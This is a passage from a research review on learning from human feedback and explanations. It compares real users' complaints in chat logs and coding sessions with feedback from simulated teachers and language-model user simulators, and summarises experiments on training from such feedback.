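Annotators write comments at researchers' request, so researchers study unprompted comments in logs of real conversations, mainly WildChat. It contains over a million conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify users' messages. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again for a better answer and added feedback, while in 4.8% they tried again by repeating the prompt. About 85% of the messages in which users tried again therefore contained feedback that a model could learn from. Only 1.3% of all messages expressed praise or satisfaction, and the rest opened a conversation or made a new request.

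That figure is an upper limit on how often users gave a reason, because the category includes any clarification or refinement of the request, and presumably also messages in which the user only says the answer was wrong. "Could you provide more details?" counts as feedback and reveals what was missing, but in many such messages users say what they want next without saying that anything was wrong before.

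*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses finer categories. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request, point out a mistake, point out a mistake and say how to correct it, or ask for clarification. Pointing out a mistake without a correction is close to the bare "bad" of the motorway example. The researchers hand-labelled just over 100 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, where the users in LMSYS were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS ones.

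Jin and colleagues classed only about 38% of the messages after the first in WildChat as feedback of any kind. The hand-labelled sample is small, and the definitions differ, but automatic counting is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback in whole conversations. It found 36% of the cases that people had marked, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message was feedback (Cohen's kappa 0.70) and less well on its type (0.60). The proportion of complaints that include a reason is therefore quite uncertain.

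### Gains and losses from real conversations

Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, revise unsatisfactory answers from WildChat based on the user's next message. They then trained the model to prefer the revisions. The training prompt also contained a summary of the user's preferences, taken from their earlier conversations. As a control, they trained another copy on new answers that it wrote without access to the old answer or the user's comment.

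| Test | Before training | New answers without comments | Rewrites with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users' own later requests | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

The comments added 5.7 points on users' own requests, where a language model compared the answers with ChatGPT's, and about one point or less on the two standard tests. As with the Reddit summaries, most of the improvement came without comments, about 70% of it in the first row. Ten participants preferred the answers of the model trained on rewrites to those of the untrained model 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare them with the control's answers.

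Liu and colleagues got worse results. They collected 20,000 conversations for each kind of training and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write better answers to the prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints. It wrote one set from the prompt alone and another from the prompt, the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. The arrows point from training without the complaint to training with it.

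| Logs and model | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, complex requests) |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on short questions in three of four cases but worsened them on complex requests in every case. Vicuna's final WildBench score was lower than the 26.0 it had before any training.

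A comparison of the answers suggests why. For the WildChat prompts, a reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher 44% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 9% of the time when its input was just the original request. If someone asks for a summary and then adds, "Now make it sound like a pirate," a pirate summary is a strange answer to the first message. Training on it teaches the model to guess at unstated wishes. Liu and colleagues similarly propose that learning to infer unspoken intentions makes a model follow clear instructions less faithfully. This is the overgeneralisation that Stephan and colleagues describe, except that here it comes from thousands of separate comments.

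Filtering probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, and filtered again for general quality. Without these filters, the gain on users' own requests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The comments therefore seem to work more as a source of suggestions for a reward model to accept or reject than as a training signal in their own right. A justified complaint has no effect if the reward model scores the improved answer below the original.

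In all these experiments on real logs, the comments were mostly about answers from a model other than the one being trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on users' replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so a user's "shorter, please" might follow a Llama answer that was already short. A company that trains on comments about its own current model would avoid this mismatch and might see larger gains.

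### Corrections to coding agents

An assistant that writes code and runs commands is harder to correct by rewriting. If a user objects to step 12 of a 40-step run, a model can write a better step 12, but the recorded results of the later steps no longer follow from it, so somebody has to rerun the task from there. Comparing the run with hindsight needs only the recorded text, so it is easier to apply to old logs, though Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on conversations rather than agent runs.

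Users of coding agents comment a lot. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", even in sessions where people left nearly all the coding to the agent. Nitpickers accounted for 36.7% of those sessions. The researchers also read the 50 sessions that a language model had rated least successful and found that the user had often interrupted and ended the session before the agent could deliver anything useful. An interruption strongly suggests that the user was displeased, but unless the user also left a message, the session doesn't record why.

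Work from 2026 mostly uses these corrections to evaluate agents or to add to their memory. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays users' sessions with a simulated user and counts how much correction each agent needs. An explicit correction gets full weight because the user is saying outright that the agent failed or misunderstood the request, and a nudge gets less. The paper reports this count separately from code correctness, since two agents can finish with similar code after very different amounts of help. In *TellOnce* (2026), a coding agent stores what it learns from corrections in long-term memory and consults it in later tasks. A stored rule is easier to inspect and delete than a change to the model's weights, but the agent still has to judge when the rule applies. The corrections came from a simulated user. When a correction was due, the simulated user's comments captured the preference of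 the real person it was imitating only about two-thirds of the time.

### What chat logs leave out

Most satisfied users say nothing, and so do many who give up. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to exclude about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations available to them because these ended after the first answer, leaving no reply to learn from. Some of those users had what they needed, and others presumably left annoyed. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and trained on 1,268 of them. A model trained this way learns most from users who continue the conversation after a disappointing answer.

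Users who comment may not share the tastes of other users. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred detailed ones. If those who prefer concise answers complain more often, training on everyone's comments together will also shorten the answers for those who prefer detail.

Users also can't complain about errors they don't notice. One of the answers in Wu and colleagues' paper wrongly names carbon dioxide, instead of argon, as the third most common gas in the atmosphere. An annotator with the reference passage can mark the error, but someone who had to ask the question probably wouldn't spot it, though they would notice if the answer was far too long. Logs are therefore likely to overrepresent complaints about length, tone and format, and underrepresent complaints about factual errors and about security holes in code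 that runs. Training on these logs could make answers more pleasing without making them more accurate, and a falling number of complaints would not reveal the problem.

Some complaints are wrong. A user may insist on a false date, or change their mind and blame the assistant for following the earlier request. In *SWE-chat*, changes of mind characterised 4.6% of the sessions left mostly to the agent and 8.0% of the others. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

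It is impossible to tell from the log alone who was right. Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing the answers themselves, giving annotators the evidence and having them look for faults in every answer. A developer could do the same with a random sample of real conversations, including those that ended without a reply from the user, and compare the faults annotators find with those users mentioned.

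## How real explanations differ from simulated ones

A simulated teacher usually has accurate information about the agent's environment, evaluates only what the agent has just done, and can answer any number of queries. People may misunderstand the situation, use feedback for purposes the designer didn't intend, or lose patience. Most studies of these differences collected labels or corrections instead of explanations, so applying their findings to explanations requires some inference.

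### False beliefs about the ground

A person may object to safe behaviour because they think it is dangerous. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested how such beliefs affect feedback in a randomised trial with 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University.

Participants helped to plan routes for Elfie, an elf who had to cross a grid of 6 by 12 tiles to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. To work out the best routes, the researchers gave each step a reward of −1, the cookie 10 and a fall −100. On stable ground, the best route runs straight past the holes. On slippery ground, Elfie has a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole from any tile next to it. Crossing such a tile loses about 33 points on average (ignoring discounting), the same as 33 extra steps, so a long detour is better. Two people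 who both want the cookie and fear the holes should therefore prefer different routes if they disagree about whether the ground is slippery.

Each participant saw maps of either dry grass or ice and snow, chosen at random. They rated how likely Elfie was to slip and planned some routes. They then received one of two messages, also chosen at random. One described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, and the other described the ground as extremely slippery and the edges as dangerous. Neither message told people which route to choose.

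After rating the risk again, participants gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that interrupted a plan and made Elfie replan from there. They never saw her walk, so they couldn't find out whether the message was true.

The researchers measured how close the resulting routes were to the best ones for slippery ground. They then used a mediation analysis to split the message's effect into a part that ran through perceived risk and a part that didn't. The first part is a × b, where a is the message's effect on perceived risk and b is the relationship between perceived risk and cautious feedback, adjusted for the message. The second part is c′. The estimates are in standard deviations, and negative ones mean the "stable" message made people less worried or less cautious.

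| Estimate | Grass | Ice and snow |
|---|---|---|
| Message to perceived risk (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Perceived risk to cautious feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Effect through perceived risk (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for a × b | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Remaining effect of the message (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Averaged over the two landscapes, the effect through perceived risk was −0.460 (95% interval −0.649 to −0.283). The message changed feedback by about one standard deviation in total, and perceived risk accounted for about 56% of that change on grass and 33% on ice.

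The rest may come from beliefs that a single rating doesn't capture, or from people doing what they thought they were supposed to do after reading the message. The study also randomised only the message, not the belief, so naturally cautious people may both rate the risk higher and choose longer routes, although the analysis adjusts for their earlier ratings and routes. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so switching from preferences to corrections would probably not solve the problem.

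Participants in the trial gave feedback without explaining their choices, but the form of an explanation would probably matter. If a worried participant picked "distance to the hole" from a list of features, a learner would take this as a preference for staying away from edges, whereas if they wrote "she might slip", someone could check whether the ground was slippery. A simulated teacher that computes its answers from the true reward and the environment's actual rules would never give either explanation by mistake.

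### What people put into an explanation

Each simulated explanation in the ITERS experiments gave a single action, feature or rule, whereas people mix these together. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched agents play StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and an army, and each wrote eight explanations of the agents' behaviour. The researchers then tagged every idea in the 240 explanations.

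People's explanations most often referred to actions and features, which supports the choice of explanation forms in ITERS. The next most common were references to time, especially to what the agent would do later. People also mentioned goals, causes, comparisons and their own uncertainty.

One participant thought the agents should keep attacking as long as they had "enough healthy marines". This has the form of a rule, with an action and a feature, but it gives no number for "enough". Another wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers for an attack. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, where one event enables a second that causes a third.

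Such reasons can refer to something outside the behaviour the person is judging. If someone complains that an attack failed because the agent never built barracks, the omission lies outside the marked segment. ITERS's action explanations couldn't express this complaint because they keep part of that segment fixed.

However, the explanations were not complaints. Participants wrote them on the same page where they predicted the agent's next move, which probably made them mention the future more often. Two of the three groups had also seen machine-generated explanations first and may have copied their form. The study is therefore a better guide to what people mention than to how often a dissatisfied user would mention each thing.

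### Feedback meant for the next action

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show what a reward was about, which was somewhat like giving a feature explanation.

The instructions described these messages as feedback and said that participants couldn't tell Sophie what to do, but many tried anyway. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards for the last object Sophie had used. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf isn't an achievement at any stage of baking a cake, so the reward only made sense as a suggestion to use the object next.

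The learning algorithm ignored which object a person rewarded and applied each reward to Sophie's last action. If someone rewarded the bowl after Sophie put the spoon down, hoping she would pick the bowl up, she became more likely to put the spoon down again. A simulated teacher that gives feedback only on the last action would never reveal this problem.

People also gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or stopped criticising her because she didn't seem to respond.

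Participants also gave more rewards once they could see that training was working, and many stopped clicking on objects when this seemed to have no effect. People might similarly stop giving reasons to a system that doesn't visibly use them.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Simulated teachers that make mistakes usually make them at random. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, used a grammar to generate humanlike explanations of moves in Frogger, an arcade game with obstacles to avoid. A neural network learned to connect the explanations with situations and actions, then guided an agent on maps that were new to it. To imitate unreliable people, the researchers gave the teacher a fixed chance of error. (The paper prints a 60% or 80% chance of *incorrect* feedback. This may be a slip for "correct", since mostly wrong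 advice would be unlikely to help.)

Across 100 runs, agents given the explanations learned faster than agents guided only by observed behaviour. On the map where obstacles filled half the spaces, only the agents given explanations finished learning within 25,000 episodes. This is useful evidence about new situations, but the explanations were generated from a grammar and the errors by a random number generator.

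Random mistakes tend to cancel out as feedback accumulates, whereas a misunderstanding can produce the same mistake every time. The difference is easy to see in policy shaping, the method that Harrison and colleagues extended. It treats each "good" or "bad" as evidence about the agent's choice of action. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, calculate the probability that an action is good as

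P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ is the number of positive judgements minus the number of negative ones, and C is the probability that any one judgement is correct. They set C to 0.7.

If a person calls a good action "bad" five times, Δ = −5 and the learner gives the action only a 1.4% chance of being good. That confidence is reasonable if the mistakes are independent, because five in a row would happen only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. But if the person misunderstands 30% of situations and judges each one the same way every time, the chance of five wrong answers is 30%. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may repeat a mistake about the same action, but they did not measure how often they do.

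Asking more people doesn't help if they share the same belief or copy from the instructions. Everyone who received the "slippery" message might share a belief, and some people in the kitchen crowd study copied from the instructions.

### People and a program judging the same moves

The original 2013 test of policy shaping used only a simulated teacher. In the 2015 study, 26 people and a program judged the same recorded moves in Pac-Man, a game about eating food pellets while avoiding a ghost. The program had learned one winning strategy and marked a move as good only if it fit that strategy. The learner used each set of judgements to guide its play, and the table gives its average score over 1,000 games.

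| Source of the judgements | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The program's judgements raised the score by 18 points on each board, while people's raised it by 36 points on one and 59 on the other. The researchers had expected the program to do better. They found that it rejected moves that belonged to another way of winning, whereas people could accept several good strategies.

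This shows that a simulated teacher with a perfect record in the game can still be a poor judge of other ways of playing. It doesn't show that people are always better teachers than programs, because a program that accepted every winning strategy might have matched them or done better. The published 95% intervals treat each person's 30 learning runs as separate samples, so they understate how much the result might change with a different 26 people.

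People were silent for about 30% of moves, and their silence was hard to interpret. When the researchers told them that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, their feedback became less useful. The learner did best when it treated silence as approval, even if people had been told that silence would count as criticism. This may be partly because the recorded moves were better than random ones, so treating them as approved was likely to be right anyway. The program, by contrast, was silent simply because it had never encountered that move in training.

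### Frustration and badly timed advice

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, found that a simulation could have led them to reject a useful design. Their agent follows a spoken direction such as "right" for several steps, much as an object keeps moving after a push. In the simulation, a programmed adviser had a 20% chance of speaking at each step. When each piece of advice lasted five steps instead of one, the agent did better at first but worse later, because it kept walking into walls and the adviser was slow to correct it.

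A person watching would quickly have told the agent to turn. With the five-step setting, just two well-timed pieces of advice, "down" and then "right", were enough for the agent to take the shortest path in every episode. The problem was that the program gave advice at random times, regardless of which advice mattered.

The researchers then had 24 people train this agent, which took directions, and a policy-shaping agent, which took spoken praise and criticism. People found the first agent less frustrating (p = 0.0046), more intelligent and clearer about how it used their input. They gave both agents about the same number of inputs, so counting inputs would not have shown the difference.

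Because the two agents used different kinds of input, the study doesn't show whether giving reasons is frustrating in itself. But people's comments suggest when it might be, because their frustration depended on whether they felt powerless, whether the agent's choices were clear, how complicated the instructions were and whether the agent responded immediately. Nobody mentioned the agent's reward or the training time, which simulations usually measure. A frustrated person may also give hasty reasons or stop altogether, which a program doesn't do even at the 700th question.

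### Assuming that feedback helped

Someone who corrects an agent also has to notice if the correction makes it worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people whose agent had to collect coloured balls and avoid lava. Participants watched the agent, marked its wrong actions and said what it should have done. The system then offered them whichever of several ready-made agents best matched their corrections.

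The researchers warned all participants that updates could make the agent worse. Most participants could compare the old and new agents before choosing one. Some watched both agents on the board where they had given their corrections, and others watched them on the board where the agents' scores differed most. When the new agent was worse overall, the first group chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the second.

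Solomon and colleagues see this as a tendency to assume that feedback helps. That is probably part of the reason, but the demonstrations could also mislead participants. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates helped on the board with the corrections, but only 65% helped on average across 18 boards. So at least a quarter of the updates that failed to help overall helped on the board with the corrections. A participant who correctly judged what they saw could therefore still choose the worse agent.

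People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so asking them which they liked would not have revealed the problem. Choosing the more informative demonstration also required a known reward to find the board where the scores differed most, so a system for real users would have to choose demonstrations another way.

Methods like ITERS continue until the user is satisfied. A simulated teacher with access to the true reward can measure the effect of each update, but a person may stop after seeing one improvement and never learn that the agent has become worse elsewhere.

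### Language models posing as users

Language models can imitate the wording of human comments much better than a grammar can, so researchers now use them as simulated users. The simulated comments may still differ from people's in other ways. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons in interactive settings as scarce, but several have appeared since.

The largest of these, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and deal with an AI agent. Thirty-one language models played the same customers in the same 165 tasks. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. People also used more accusatory language, while many of the models politely tried something else. The agent completed 63.6%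 of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

GPT-5.1 and people also rated the same conversations, on scales with three to five options. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did and willingness to use it again 0.83 points higher, but it rated task success slightly lower. Training on its ratings could therefore favour an agent that it rates as pleasant and natural but people find robotic.

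A model that behaves like people does not necessarily rate things as they do. In the paper's main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku's ratings agreed best with people's, but its overall similarity to people was among the lowest. General ability was not a reliable guide to how humanlike a model was either. Describing human habits in one model's prompt to make it more realistic brought some of its behaviour closer to people's, but lowered its overall similarity from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

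Real users also vary more than simulated ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares communication styles in coding and writing tasks, using a distance that is 0 when two groups behave identically. The distance between groups of real users was 0.029 in coding and 0.023 in writing. Of seven commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, at distances of 0.202 and 0.327. The distance reflects any mismatch, so too little variety is only one possible cause. However, Zhou and colleagues also found the simulated customers' style too uniform.

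### Who objects to what

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to comparing real and simulated complaints about the same behaviour. Huang took 1,777 real conversations from WildChat in which the assistant clearly agreed or disagreed with an opinion the user had stated. A language model, gpt-6-luna, then wrote its own version of the user's next message. The table shows how often the real and simulated users disputed the assistant's reply.

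| Assistant's reply | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagreed with the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agreed with the user, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agreed with the user, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, while simulated users objected mainly when it was wrong, even if the error had come from them. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was wrong.

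Training data from this simulator would therefore contain many complaints about factual errors that real users miss. These complaints could make an assistant more accurate, but they would misrepresent what its users dislike. Showing the simulator examples of real replies brought its overall rate of objections closer to people's, but didn't change when it objected.

These results depend on language models' labels for both the objections and the correctness of the replies. The problem also varies between simulators. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much as people did, but they objected far too often, in up to 50% of cases after a disagreement. Huang measured whether users objected, but not the reasons they gave.

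### The missing comparison in training

None of these comparisons between people and language models measured the effect on a trained agent. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) warns that such differences make simulators less useful for training, but its remedy is to train a better simulator with critiques from another language model.

None of these studies trained the same learner on both people's and a program's explanations of the same behaviour. The experiments with ITERS, EXPAND and the other methods for learning from explanations didn't either. EXPAND used both human and programmed teachers, but in separate experiments. Gong and colleagues compared a model's marks with human gaze, which isn't an explanation of a fault.

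Huang also cites *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised fine-tuning with human and simulated users, and reports that participants and their "simulated twins" showed similar slopes. This presumably means their responses changed by similar amounts as conditions changed. Huang's description doesn't mention explanations.

The missing comparison between human and simulated explanations could follow the design of the Pac-Man study. Everyone in that study judged the same recordings, so the researchers could reuse each person's judgements in 30 learning runs and compare them fairly with the program's. Similarly, people and a program could explain the faults in a fixed set of recordings. Training a further group of learners on the labels alone would show how much each set of explanations added.

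### What simulation is good for

The most obvious reason to use simulated teachers is to save people's time. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would have needed about 58 hours to answer the queries for one version of Karalus's method, not counting the time to mark important moments. Recorded answers would be of limited use in later runs, because each agent produces its own behaviour for people to judge. Testing on the users of a real product can also make the product worse for them, as *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (2025) notes.

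Simulations are also repeatable, so an experimenter can change one property of the teacher and keep everything else the same. Bignold and colleagues did this when they halved their simulated user's accuracy. The errors don't have to be random. In the Elfie task, for example, a program could compute its corrections for slippery ground while the agent moved on stable ground. Its mistakes would then come from a false assumption, as many human mistakes do, and the researchers would know exactly what the assumption was.

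A known true reward also makes results easy to score, whereas studies with people have to ask participants again afterwards or assign them preferences. But a known reward can be a poor measure of what people want. In the customer-service study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes. Some of these people may have been mistaken, but later audits also found problems with the tasks and the check.

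Simulated teachers can make a method look better or worse than it is, which makes their weaknesses harder to allow for. The simulated customers made the agent look more capable, but the Pac-Man program made policy shaping look less useful, and the badly timed advice made a good setting look poor. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents stays the same. A similar check on a method that learns from explanations would need people to give their own reasons as well as their labels.
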